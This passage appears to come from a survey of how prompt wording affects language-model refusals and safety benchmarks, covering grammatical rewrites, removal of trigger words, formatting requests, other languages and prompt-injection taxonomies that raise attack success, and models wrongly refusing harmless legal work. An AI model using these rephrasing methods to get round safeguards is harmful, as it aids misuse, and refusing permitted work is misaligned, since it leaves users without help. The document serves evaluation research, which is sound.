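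Picking the worst of seven forms for each model inflates the rise a little, since some form will always come out highest by chance. But the conditional was the worst form on all 16 models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. In three of the eight model families (Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek), the larger model had the bigger gap.

WildGuard, an open model, classified the answers. It agreed with human labels on 110 of 120 answers, and in nine of the ten disagreements it marked as a refusal an answer that the human considered compliance. It therefore probably missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged. False alarms still add up over ten tries. They would also affect the results for commands, so the error should largely cancel, but a rise of 15 points is much less certain than one of 71.

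Commands are not always the safest form. When Xie and colleagues turned the commands in *SORRY-Bench* into questions, six of their eight models complied less often, by 2 to 13 points. The two studies differ in their models, requests, judges and number of tries, and any of these could explain the different results. They may also have used different kinds of question. "Can you explain how to store rice?" still asks the model to do something, while "How do people store rice?" asks about the world. The evidence for an effect on refusal rates is much stronger for the conditional than for the plain question.

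### Recognizing harm and refusing it

A model might answer a harmful conditional because it fails to notice the harm in an unfamiliar kind of sentence. Klerings and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal numbers instead of its answers. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the prompt to get a single list, h, for each layer. They then calculated the average h for harmful commands, μ_harmful, and for harmless ones, μ_harmless. A new prompt gets the score

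cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If the score, averaged over the layers, is zero or more, the probe labels the prompt harmful.

They built the probe from 70% of the commands and tested it on the remaining requests in all eight forms. Its accuracy was about 70% in each form (chance is 50%), even though the attack success rate varied widely between forms. So the models' activations seem to carry about as much information about harm in a conditional as in a command. This fits an earlier result. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in the activations. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays in place.

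The probe's 70% accuracy is lower than the model's own, though. Gemma-2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands and answered 75 of the 100 harmless ones, so it was correct in 87.5% of cases. A model can evidently use information that this kind of probe misses, and that information might still depend on grammar.

Gemma's refusals are better evidence for the same conclusion. With conditionals, it correctly refused 76 harmful requests and answered 92 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 84%. Accuracy ranges from 83% to 91% across the eight forms and is highest for the passive question. When the wording changed from a command to a conditional, the model refused 24 fewer harmful requests and 17 fewer harmless ones. It still separated the two groups almost as well, but refused less often overall. This fits the threshold account of refusal that Miao and colleagues gave for distress. A tester who sends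 only harmful prompts can't tell whether a model refuses less of everything or has stopped recognizing harm.

### An internal feature for commands

Klerings and colleagues then looked for what makes Gemma-2 2B refuse commands more readily. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Many features respond to something people can name, and an automatic tool suggests labels for them.

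Earlier research had identified a direction in Gemma's internal numbers that tracks refusal. The researchers took harmful conditionals that the model had answered and calculated which features in its first five layers would strengthen the refusal signal most if they were more active. They kept the features that, in a separate collection of ordinary sentences, were more active for commands than for conditionals. They then chose candidates from these by hand and concentrated on one labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

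To test whether this feature affects refusal, the researchers amplified it while Gemma processed each prompt. Gemma had previously answered 97 harmful prompts in the seven other forms, but it refused all 97 with the feature amplified. As a control, the researchers amplified three randomly chosen features by the same factor, which turned an average of 18.21% of the answers into refusals. This suggests that disturbing the model can cause some refusals by itself, but far fewer than amplifying this feature does.

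Suppressing the feature had a weaker effect. Of the 100 harmful commands Gemma had refused, it now gave harmful answers to 8% and harmless ones to 23%, such as a reflective essay in place of the hateful one requested. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a combination of harmful content and command form. Command form alone is not enough, since three larger models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands with no hint of harm.

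The experiment shows that the feature can control refusal, but it is less clear how much it normally does, because the researchers amplified it to one and a half times its maximum natural activity. They also selected the feature because it strengthens the refusal signal, whereas they picked the comparison features at random. A stricter control would use features that strengthen the signal equally but are unrelated to grammar.

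The feature is also probably not purely grammatical. Another Gemma feature, labelled as relating to phrases that begin with "how to", turned 95.9% of the harmful answers into refusals. In Qwen-2.5 7B, a feature labelled "instructions" did so for 97.2%, and in Llama-3.1 8B, one labelled as relating to seeking guidance or instructions did so for 98.2%. These labels suggest that the models react to signs that someone wants instructions. A command is the plainest such sign, and a conditional about an unnamed person is a weaker one. If so, the signal depends on both grammar and meaning.

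### Commands in the training data

Developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training datasets of three open model families, Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3, and classified the last sentence of each English prompt. Depending on the dataset and the stage of post-training, 59% to 87% of these sentences were commands, and 96% to 97% were in the active voice.

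These percentages cover all the prompts, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The safety prompts for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 mix commands and questions more evenly, so the percentages do not establish that these models saw refusals mainly after commands. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for the general mechanism. It found that models associate sentence structures with the subjects they accompany in training, sometimes strongly enough to override the meaning of a prompt, and that this can weaken refusals in OLMo-2-7B.

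To test the cause directly, Klerings and colleagues trained three versions of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which has had no post-training. All three used a tenth of a Tulu-3 dataset. One version was trained without safety examples. For the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data, written only as commands for one version and in a mixture of forms for the other. The table shows the share of the 100 harmful requests that each version answered harmfully at least once in ten tries.

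| Form of the request | No safety data | Safety data in commands | Safety data in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Nominalized | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

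Training on safety data written as commands taught the model to refuse commands and statements, but hardly affected its responses to conditionals. When the data included varied grammatical forms, the attack success rate (ASR) on conditionals fell from 85% to 8%, and scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed little. The middle column also helps explain the original past-tense result, since the ASR rises from 0% to 38% when a command becomes a present-tense question, and by another 20 points when the question is put in the past tense. So on this model, about two thirds of the past-tense effect comes from phrasing the request as a question.

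Some of the gap existed without any refusal training. The version without safety data gave harmful answers to 38% of the commands and 90% of the conditionals, a difference of 52 points. Adding safety data written as commands widened the difference to 85 points. The initial 52 points may come from the base model, from the other 99% of the training data, or from changes that the rewriting made to the requests.

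However, the varied data made the model worse at refusing commands, with attack success on them rising from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the varied set contained fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of the training data, still mostly commands, trained the model to obey them. They think training on more than a tenth of the dataset might reduce the problem. The same rewriting model produced the varied training examples and the test prompts, in the same forms, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied training would protect a model against a form it had never seen.

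Training a model to refuse past-tense requests may also make it refuse harmless ones, which the tests of general ability do not measure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this over-refusal when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the ASR on past-tense questions fell from 74% to 24%, and the model refused 6% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. When refusals made up 5% of the examples, the ASR fell to zero, but the model refused 22% of the borderline requests.

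### What a suite of commands would report

A suite that contains only commands, such as AdvBench, would rank the two Llama versions with safety data in the wrong order for most purposes, because it tests the form on which refusal training is strongest. The version trained on commands would have an ASR of 0% on such a suite, against 23% for the version with varied training. Averaged over all eight forms, however, their ASRs are 41% and 12%.

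Which version is better depends on how many requests are phrased as commands. If commands make up a share c of requests and the other seven forms are equally common, the expected ASR is 47.3% × (1 − c) for the version trained on commands and 23% × c + 9.9% × (1 − c) for the other. The version trained on commands has the lower ASR only when c is above about 62%. If an attacker can pick the form, the other version is better, because its worst-case ASR is 23%, compared with 85% for the version trained on commands.

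Ordinary users seem to be moving away from fully spelled-out requests. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share. Requests became more indirect and more fragmentary, and the share that explicitly named the action wanted fell by 14.9 percentage points. Few of these users were trying to get round a refusal, so the figures are weak evidence of how attackers write. But they make a test suite of complete, explicit commands hard to defend as a sample of how people write.

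A language model can produce a few extra grammatical forms in one step, so they are easy to add. Like new tones, they belong alongside the commands. Without the commands, the same tester would never discover that varied training had raised the ASR on commands to 23%.

### Changed meanings and newer models

Changing a request's grammar can also change what it means. For example, the past-tense question "How did people store cooked rice?" could be about life before refrigerators. Klerings and colleagues checked samples of their rewrites for correct grammar and the intended form, which is a weaker check than asking people whether each version still means the same thing.

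OpenAI (2025) tested its own and Anthropic's models on 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered a past-tense question about racism by describing segregation laws and propaganda, much as a history textbook would, and OpenAI counted both answers as failures. o4-mini answered a question about past wrongdoing with detailed practical advice, which is much harder to excuse. A judge that checks only whether the model answered would score the two cases the same.

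OpenAI found Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 generally robust, but most vulnerable to the past tense. Its own reasoning model o3 resisted the past tense better, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. The company reports that its automatic grader made many errors, so the ranking is more informative than the scores. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) later tested GPT-4o and got harmful answers to 4 of 20 past-tense requests (20%) and to none of the direct ones. The 95% confidence interval is 8% to 42%, below the 57% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured on the first try, though they used different requests.

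Klerings and colleagues tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and only in English. They used only 100 requests, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The closest evidence from another language comes from Kim (2026), whose *Same Intent, Different Actions* tested Korean requests to AI agents, which can act through software tools. Kim gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmful tasks, each in a neutral wording and in five versions that added a fixed opening, such as a claim of urgency or authority. Qwen3-8B never broke a safety rule with the neutral wording, but each of the other five versions led to violations in 0.6% to 5.8% of runs. These openings change tone and context more than grammar, and the differences for urgency were not statistically significant in a follow-up with closer controls. Whether conditionals weaken refusals in any language other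 than English is still unknown.

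## Overt wording, formatting, dialect and stated context

Vocabulary, like grammar, affects refusals. A phrase such as "without getting caught" signals that something is wrong with a request, and a model may refuse because of the phrase alone, regardless of how the answer could be used. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, call such expressions triggering cues. They argue that AdvBench and HarmBench contain so many cues that a low attack success rate (ASR) mostly reflects how well a model recognizes them.

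### Words that announce harm

Golchin and Wetter distinguish words that sound bad anywhere, such as "steal", from words that sound bad only in a harmful request, such as "step-by-step". They listed the 40 most frequent words in the two suites combined, then the most frequent two-word and three-word phrases, and marked examples they considered overt. The lists don't give the share of prompts that contain a cue. Golchin and Wetter also assert that real attackers rarely write so openly, but they don't compare the prompts with a sample of real attacks.

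Their evidence on repetition is firmer. They converted every prompt into an embedding and counted a prompt as unique if its similarity to every other prompt in the suite was below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum, about 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were unique, compared with about 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even at 0.95, more than 45% of the AdvBench prompts had a near-duplicate.

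The 11% understates the share of distinct requests in AdvBench, because every cluster of near-copies still contains at least one. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each cluster, using a threshold of 0.9, 207 prompts remained, or 40%. The comparison with GSM8K probably also makes AdvBench look somewhat more repetitive than it is, since GSM8K's math problems are longer and have their own names and numbers. HarmBench is a fairer comparison because its prompts are also mostly short harmful commands. At a threshold of 0.85, 84% of them were unique, so a suite of such commands does not have to be as repetitive as AdvBench.

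A model that refuses one near-copy of a request will probably refuse the others, so refusing all 520 prompts is about as informative as refusing 207 different ones. The requests with the most copies also have the most influence on the average.

### Taking the cues out

To test whether the cues matter, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request to remove them but keep its purpose. They sent both versions to ten models released between 2024 and 2026. The average ASR rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on the 207 AdvBench requests and from 10.55% to 79.10% on the 200 HarmBench requests. On StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the method, it rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

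Results on the original wording also poorly predicted which models would do worst on the rewrites. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of the original AdvBench requests, while Grok 4 answered 17.87%. On the rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest ASR of the ten models, at 95.65%.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the cues cause most refusals, but their experiment can't establish this because the rewriting changed the setting as well as the vocabulary. The rewrites moved requests into an invented world where a real group or institution could act as a cue. Fiction may have a large effect of its own, though the study of science-fiction stories could not isolate it. Separating the two effects would require one set of rewrites that changes only the vocabulary and another that changes only the setting.

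It is also uncertain how often the rewrites kept the original purpose. Golchin and Wetter had GPT-4o describe the harm behind each original request, and a judge model then decided whether the answer to the rewritten request furthered that harm and would work in the real world. If the rewrite had lost its purpose, the answer should have counted as safe. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends entirely on the judge, GPT-5.1, which also wrote the rewrites. Golchin and Wetter report that humans checked the answers, but they don't report a human check of the rewritten requests.

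In the human check, three experts labelled 100 answers, and the judge agreed with the majority on safety for 90 of them. If about 85% of those answers were unsafe, as in the main results, this is only slightly better than calling every answer unsafe, which would match the experts about 85% of the time. The experts agreed with one another on safety only 82% of the time, and on whether an answer was practical 77% of the time. The judge, however, rated more than 99% of the unsafe answers to the AdvBench rewrites as practical.

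Judge errors alone are very unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the judge would have had to wrongly flag about 87% of the harmless answers. The result is good evidence that models that refuse nearly all of AdvBench can still fail on disguised versions of the same requests, but much weaker evidence that the words themselves explain the difference. Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data labelling and could benefit from a finding that free datasets are inadequate. Anyone can recompute the duplication figures from the public prompts, but the 87.54% figure depends on many more judgement calls.

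### Instructions that make a request easier to answer

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Style Breaks Safety* for the seemingly opposite conclusion that benchmark wording makes models look less safe than they are. A typical prompt combines a core request with an instruction about the form of the answer. In "Create a list of foods that spoil quickly", for example, the core request is "foods that spoil quickly". They had GPT-4o extract the core request from each of 2,134 harmful prompts in seven benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench, using only the prompt's own words.

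Of the 36 models tested, 32 had a higher attack success rate on the full prompts than on the bare requests. The increase was largest for Mistral models, while Gemma and Llama models showed smaller or negative differences. Two other judge models gave similar results. The 36 tested models date from 2023 to 2025, and all but GPT-4o mini have open weights.

The two papers even disagree about particular phrases. Golchin and Wetter count "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions" as cues that provoke refusals. For Xiao and colleagues, an instruction to write a tutorial is a formatting request that encourages the model to comply. Both could be right, because an ASR combines two probabilities:

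ASR = P(no refusal) × P(harmful answer, given no refusal)

A lower attack success rate (ASR) for bare requests doesn't imply more refusals. In an invented example, a model answers a full benchmark prompt 10% of the time, and 80% of those answers are harmful, so the ASR is 8%. The model might answer the bare request 15% of the time, but with only 40% of those answers harmful because the request doesn't specify what to produce. The ASR would then be 6%, and removing the instruction would have reduced both refusals and harmful answers.

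The extraction also sometimes removed content along with the formatting. In one published example, the shortened request no longer specifies which patients it concerns. A vaguer request tends to get a vaguer answer, which a judge is less likely to call harmful. Xiao and colleagues inspected 100 pairs by hand and checked all of them with an entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another. But a detailed sentence can imply a less detailed version of itself, so the entailment check may miss lost details.

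Xiao and colleagues avoided most of this problem in a smaller experiment, in which they extracted 50 core requests by hand and added instructions for six kinds of answer. On average over the 36 models, asking for a list raised the attack success rate (ASR) by only 1.5 percentage points, code by 3.5 and a legal document by 5.1. Asking for a poem raised it by 10.2 points, a news story by 13.4 and an answer in Shakespearean English by 28.7. The effects varied considerably between models. For example, the instruction to write a legal document raised the ASR of only 16 of them.

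These instructions affect the form of the answer, whereas the poetry experiments wrote the request itself in verse. A suite can easily vary the form of one without varying the other.

Training seems to explain part of the formatting effect. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless instructions to write poems, its ASR on harmful requests for poems rose by 39.4 points. Adding 50 safety examples in their original wording limited the rise to 16.6 points. When they reworded the safety examples as requests for poems, the ASR fell by 1.5 points instead. This resembles the result for grammar, where safety examples in the form of commands did little to protect a model against conditionals.

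Xiao and colleagues treat the bare request as the baseline and call the attack success rate on the full prompts inflated. Golchin and Wetter call the measured safety inflated because they compare the same kind of prompts with disguised ones. No wording is neutral enough to serve as the true baseline for both. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting results for bare requests and common formats separately, which avoids this problem because readers can see which wording each rate belongs to.

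### One word in a harmless prompt

Changing a single word while keeping the setting the same gives a cleaner measure of vocabulary's effect. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with wrongly refused prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look harmful but are not. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They used the models' internal activations to find the word that contributed most to the refusal, then replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations.

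This one change lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, the researchers replaced a word that had little influence on refusal, and the rate changed by at most two points. The control matters because they had selected prompts that the models refused, and some of those refusals would have disappeared on a second try without any change in wording.

However, the synonyms didn't always preserve the meaning. Zhang and colleagues used two other language models to check whether the old and new prompts made the same request. GPT-6 Luna classified 61% of the pairs as equivalent, and Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 79% as equivalent. On the pairs that GPT-6 Luna classified as equivalent, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points, so changes of meaning may account for a sizeable part of the original effect. No people checked the pairs. The researchers also chose the most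 influential word in each prompt, so replacing an arbitrary word would have a smaller effect.

They also deleted phrases such as "what steps" and "without getting caught" from harmless prompts. Refusals fell by 4 to 50 points, which supports Golchin and Wetter's view that such phrases provoke refusals. But the two judges accepted only 7% to 13% of the shortened prompts as making the same request as the originals. Deleting "what steps" removes the request for steps along with a phrase that models have learned to associate with harmful requests.

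The same problem limits how far anyone can separate cues from harmful requests. For a quarter of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no synonym that kept the meaning without a harmful association, because the influential word named the harm. Where they could substitute a word, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, but the harmfulness of the answers rose by at most four points. Many of the extra answers evidently gave little harmful help. A tester who counted refusals would have reported a much larger safety problem than one who read the answers.

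These effects are far smaller than the 84-point rise that Golchin and Wetter found on AdvBench. The experiments used different models and measures, and replacing one word changes a request much less than rewriting all of it. Still, the gap is reason to suspect that the change of setting contributed heavily to that rise.

### Saying who is asking

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-4B refuses less often when a prompt ends with a single word suggesting a legitimate purpose, such as authorization, education or professional work. None of the six groups of words detectably lowered refusals, and words about containment raised them by 7.5 points.

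Describing the user's job more fully can backfire more seriously. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) studied lawyers who run small models on their own machines to keep case files confidential. They took 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts on subjects such as violence and illegal activity, and introduced the user as a defence lawyer or as counsel at a national supreme court. Refusals rose significantly in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, but not in Qwen3 8B, which refused 21 of the 1,000 prompts before the introduction was added.

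For Gemma and Apertus, the legal introductions caused more refusals than an opening that told the model to ignore its restrictions. Perhaps these models treat any claim of authority before a sensitive question as a sign of manipulation. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't include an unrelated job for comparison. If "I am a baker" had the same effect, the cause would be the self-introduction, not the legal role.

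Kucherenko and colleagues then tested the models on real criminal cases. They split the factual sections of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. The table shows the share of paragraphs each model refused, first without an introduction and then with the supreme-court one.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3 8B |
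|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8% → 69.0% | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| French | 12.5% → 23.4% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| German | 25.6% → 28.5% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

A court clerk writing in English who followed the common advice to state their role would find Llama nearly useless but would notice no change in Gemma. Results in one language also don't predict results in another. Stating the role had by far its largest effect on Llama in English and on Apertus in French.

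Claims of authority don't always increase refusals. In *SORRY-Bench*, persuasion techniques, which can include such claims, made 2024 models fulfil more harmful requests in almost every case. The models and introductions differ too much to combine the results, but a stated role could plausibly lower refusals of harmful requests in one model and raise refusals of harmless ones in another. A test suite with only harmful prompts would miss the second model's extra refusals.

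### Answering on someone else's behalf

Prompts can also introduce a person other than the user. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how someone from a given group would classify a text. They used three classification tasks, nine versions of the instructions and 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. Testing every combination would have taken too many model runs, so they sampled personas and instructions at random for each text.

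The models refused 1.37% of the logic questions, 5.64% of the questions about politeness and 14.68% of those about offensive language. Two old models, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, account for most of the last figure. They refused 76.54% and 87.36% of the time, while the other 14 models averaged about 5%. Qwen2.5-32B never refused. Newer models in the Llama and Qwen families generally refused less, but Gemma 2 models refused more than the first generation of Gemma.

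Naming a persona made some models refuse more often on the offensiveness task, raising Gemma 2-9B's refusal rate by about 13 percentage points and Qwen1.5-32B's by 17. Across models, refusals were most common for a Black persona (14.67%), followed by a White one (12.34%), and least common for an able-bodied one (4.24%). The high rates for both racial personas suggest that many models react more to the mention of race than to a particular race. Some refusals may be reasonable, since asking how "a Black person" would judge a text invites a stereotype.

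Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that refusals depended most on the model, then on the task, then on the persona. They conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects. The required answer format also mattered. When the instructions let the models answer freely, Gemma 2-9B refused 39.65% of the offensiveness prompts, three times its average across all instructions. A test suite that allows only one-word answers could therefore miss most of the effect. The results also don't show how models treat users who mention their own race or religion, because nobody in this experiment did.

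### Dialect and the systems that judge text

Dialect has been a known problem for automatic moderation since at least 2019. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review the evidence in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in.

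These studies tested classifiers of social media posts, so they don't measure how often any chatbot refuses. They matter for red-teaming because similar classifiers filter prompts and judge answers. If a filter blocks harmless messages in a dialect, users get a refusal even if the chatbot would have answered. If a judge model has the same bias, it may label an answer harmful merely because the answer imitates the user's dialect. *SORRY-Bench* tested uncommon dialects on chatbots, but only with harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the same models refuse ordinary questions in those dialects.

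Sabadin and colleagues' own experiment covers languages rather than dialects. They tested five open moderation systems on implicit hate, which contains no slurs or explicit insults. They also tested them on harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to reject it. Native speakers wrote or checked the statements in 11 languages. The table shows results for two of the newer systems, in English and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

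| System and language | Hateful statements flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, English | 99.3% | 60.7% |
| PolyGuard, romanised Hindi | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 91.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, romanised Hindi | 22.9% | 19.9% |

PolyGuard flags most of the harmless look-alikes in English (last column), so its almost perfect result on hateful statements is misleading on its own. Qwen3Guard flags hateful and harmless Hindi at nearly the same rate, so it can barely tell them apart. Counting only false alarms would be just as misleading, because Qwen3Guard would seem to treat Hindi speakers better than English speakers.

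The test is somewhat unfair to both systems because their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that makes safety software and has an interest in showing that existing tools fail. But the statements are public, and the comparison between the two columns doesn't depend on the researchers' theory about why the systems fail.

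Language also changes how chatbots respond to ordinary benchmark prompts. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) translated HarmBench's plain requests into nine languages and found that Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 3% and 8% in English and all nine other languages.

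### Harmless prompts in every style

A suite that claims to cover a style needs harmless requests in that style as well as harmful ones. If it contains only harmful prompts, a model can get a perfect score in a dialect by refusing everything written in it. Testers should rewrite both sets with the same method, so that any oddities of the rewriting affect them equally. They should also report the two refusal rates side by side for each style, because an average over styles would hide the fact that a model refuses too much in French and too little in German.

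The measured effect of a style also depends on which harmless prompts are used. With the supreme-court introduction, Gemma's refusals of French OR-Bench prompts rose from about 6% to 13%, but its refusals of the French court paragraphs stayed below half a percent. OR-Bench prompts are designed to resemble harmful requests, so a small shift toward caution is enough to turn many answers into refusals. The court paragraphs are closer to what a lawyer would submit. Borderline prompts are better for detecting whether a style affects a model, while ordinary prompts give a better estimate of how often users would notice the effect.

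## Counting which categories of style a suite contains

Reporting refusal rates by style requires a style label on every prompt. A tester can also use those labels to count how often each style occurs and see which ones are missing. To do this, the tester chooses dimensions, such as tone and grammatical form, lists the categories of each, labels the prompts and counts them. Most mistakes come from the steps before counting.

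### Choosing dimensions and categories

Some of the most explicit category schemes come from research on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present one, called PIAtlas, in *SoK*. They kept the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text could change. This gave them six classes of change, including changes to the reason to comply, the imagined situation and the legibility of the text. They divided the six classes into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Keeping the question about cooked rice fixed and varying everything else will soon produce a similar list of dimensions for style.

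*The Devil is in the Context* includes a dimension only if no other dimension already captures it and changing it affects which defences work. For style, the second condition would instead require evidence that changing the dimension affects refusals. Grammatical form easily meets this condition.

Categories also need rules for telling them apart. In PIAtlas, real-world time pressure counts as social engineering, but marking an instruction as important counts as manipulating the instruction. The 11 tones that Panda and Rai tested list polite separately from flattering, and fearful separately from desperate. Without a rule for distinguishing the tones in each pair, two careful people could easily label the same prompt differently.

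The number of categories also affects the coverage figure. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, used PIAtlas to categorize the successful injections of an automated attacker, adding one sub-technique for a total of 132. The injections covered all six classes, 31 of the 34 techniques (91%) and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques (59%). Anyone who reports a coverage figure therefore has to publish the list of categories used to calculate it.

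### Who assigns the labels

Whoever writes a prompt can label it with the style they were aiming for. This takes no extra work, and it is the natural method when a language model writes one prompt per category, but the prompt may not match the intended style. AutoPI, the attacker in a study by Damianakis and Psounis, writes each injection to fit a particular sub-technique. When Damianakis and Psounis had 132 successful injections labelled again from the text alone, 97 (73%) matched the intended sub-technique and 112 (85%) the intended class. The second set of labels has errors too, so 27% is only a rough estimate of how often AutoPI missed the intended sub-technique.

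Tone labels should describe how a prompt reads, whatever its writer intended, because the model under test receives only the text. A prompt that was meant to sound frightened but only sounds polite belongs with the polite ones. Intention is the right basis for some other labels. For example, *The Devil is in the Context* classifies an injection by whether the attacker means to leave the user's own task intact, because the agent's behaviour can vary from run to run.

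Human raters can judge how a prompt reads, but they are slow and they disagree. Their backgrounds also matter, since one rater may understand slang that another doesn't. At least two people should label the same sample, and the tester should correct their agreement for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. The correction is especially important when one tone dominates the suite. If two raters labeled prompts at random without reading them, each calling 95% neutral and spreading the rest evenly over ten other tones, they would still agree on about 90% of the prompts.

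A language model can label thousands of prompts. For PIAtlas, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack templates and quoted the words it based each label on, which makes the labels easy to audit. Damianakis and Psounis compared them with one author's labels for 300 templates, and the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. They acknowledge that with only one human annotator, they can't tell whether a second would have agreed. Repeated runs of the model matched each other even more closely, at 0.99 and 0.97, but this measures only consistency, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

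Even a small error rate can fill rare categories with mistakes. Imagine a suite of 200 prompts that are all neutral, and a classifier that mislabels 5% of them, spreading its errors evenly over ten other tones. The chance that a given absent tone gets at least one false label is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

so about six of the ten will seem to be present. The remedy is cheap: a person reads every prompt in any category that has only a few. Finding the opposite error, a fearful prompt that the classifier called neutral, takes a sample from the large category as well.

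Safety filters can also interfere with automatic labelling. In the AutoPI study, the model provider's filter blocked 384 of 7,455 labelling calls. The researchers dropped the texts left with too few labels, which removed about 10% of one competing attacker's successes on the main benchmark and 5% of another's, but almost none of AutoPI's. Missing labels could therefore slightly bias a comparison between attackers.

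### Share filled, entropy and Gini-Simpson

Once every prompt has one label, the simplest measure is the share of categories filled. If the list has S categories and F of them contain at least one prompt, the share is

F / S

This ignores how many prompts each category has. Normalized Shannon entropy takes the proportions into account. With p_i as the share of prompts in category i, it is

−Σ p_i ln p_i / ln S

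where an empty category contributes zero. The result is 0 when all prompts are in one category and 1 when they are spread evenly. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, which applies measures from ecology to software testing, gives the example of two categories. A 50/50 split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores 0.47.

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two prompts drawn at random, putting the first back before drawing the second, belong to different categories:

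1 − Σ p_i²

Its maximum is 1 − 1/S, or 0.91 for 11 categories.

A suite of 200 prompts might have 190 neutral prompts and one in each of ten other tones. All 11 categories are filled, so the first measure is 100%. The entropy is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 10 × 0.005 ln 0.005 ≈ 0.314, and dividing by ln 11 ≈ 2.398 gives 0.13. The Gini-Simpson index is 1 − (0.95² + 10 × 0.005²) ≈ 0.10. The table compares this suite with two others of the same size.

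| Suite of 200 prompts | Categories filled | Normalized entropy | Gini-Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 neutral, one in each of ten other tones | 100% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 100 neutral, 100 angry | 18% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 18 or 19 in each of the 11 tones | 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The second suite has nine empty tones but is more even than the first by both measures, so a count of filled categories and a measure of evenness cannot replace each other. The choice of S also matters, because dividing by the logarithm of the number of filled categories would give the second suite a perfect normalized entropy of 1.

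A suite that estimates failure rates in normal use needs tones in their normal proportions, not an even spread. But for a suite meant to find weaknesses in any tone, one prompt per tone is far too few. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of fearful prompts, a single fearful prompt will miss the problem nine times out of ten. A 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer requires 29 independent prompts, and using that many for each of the 11 tones requires 319.

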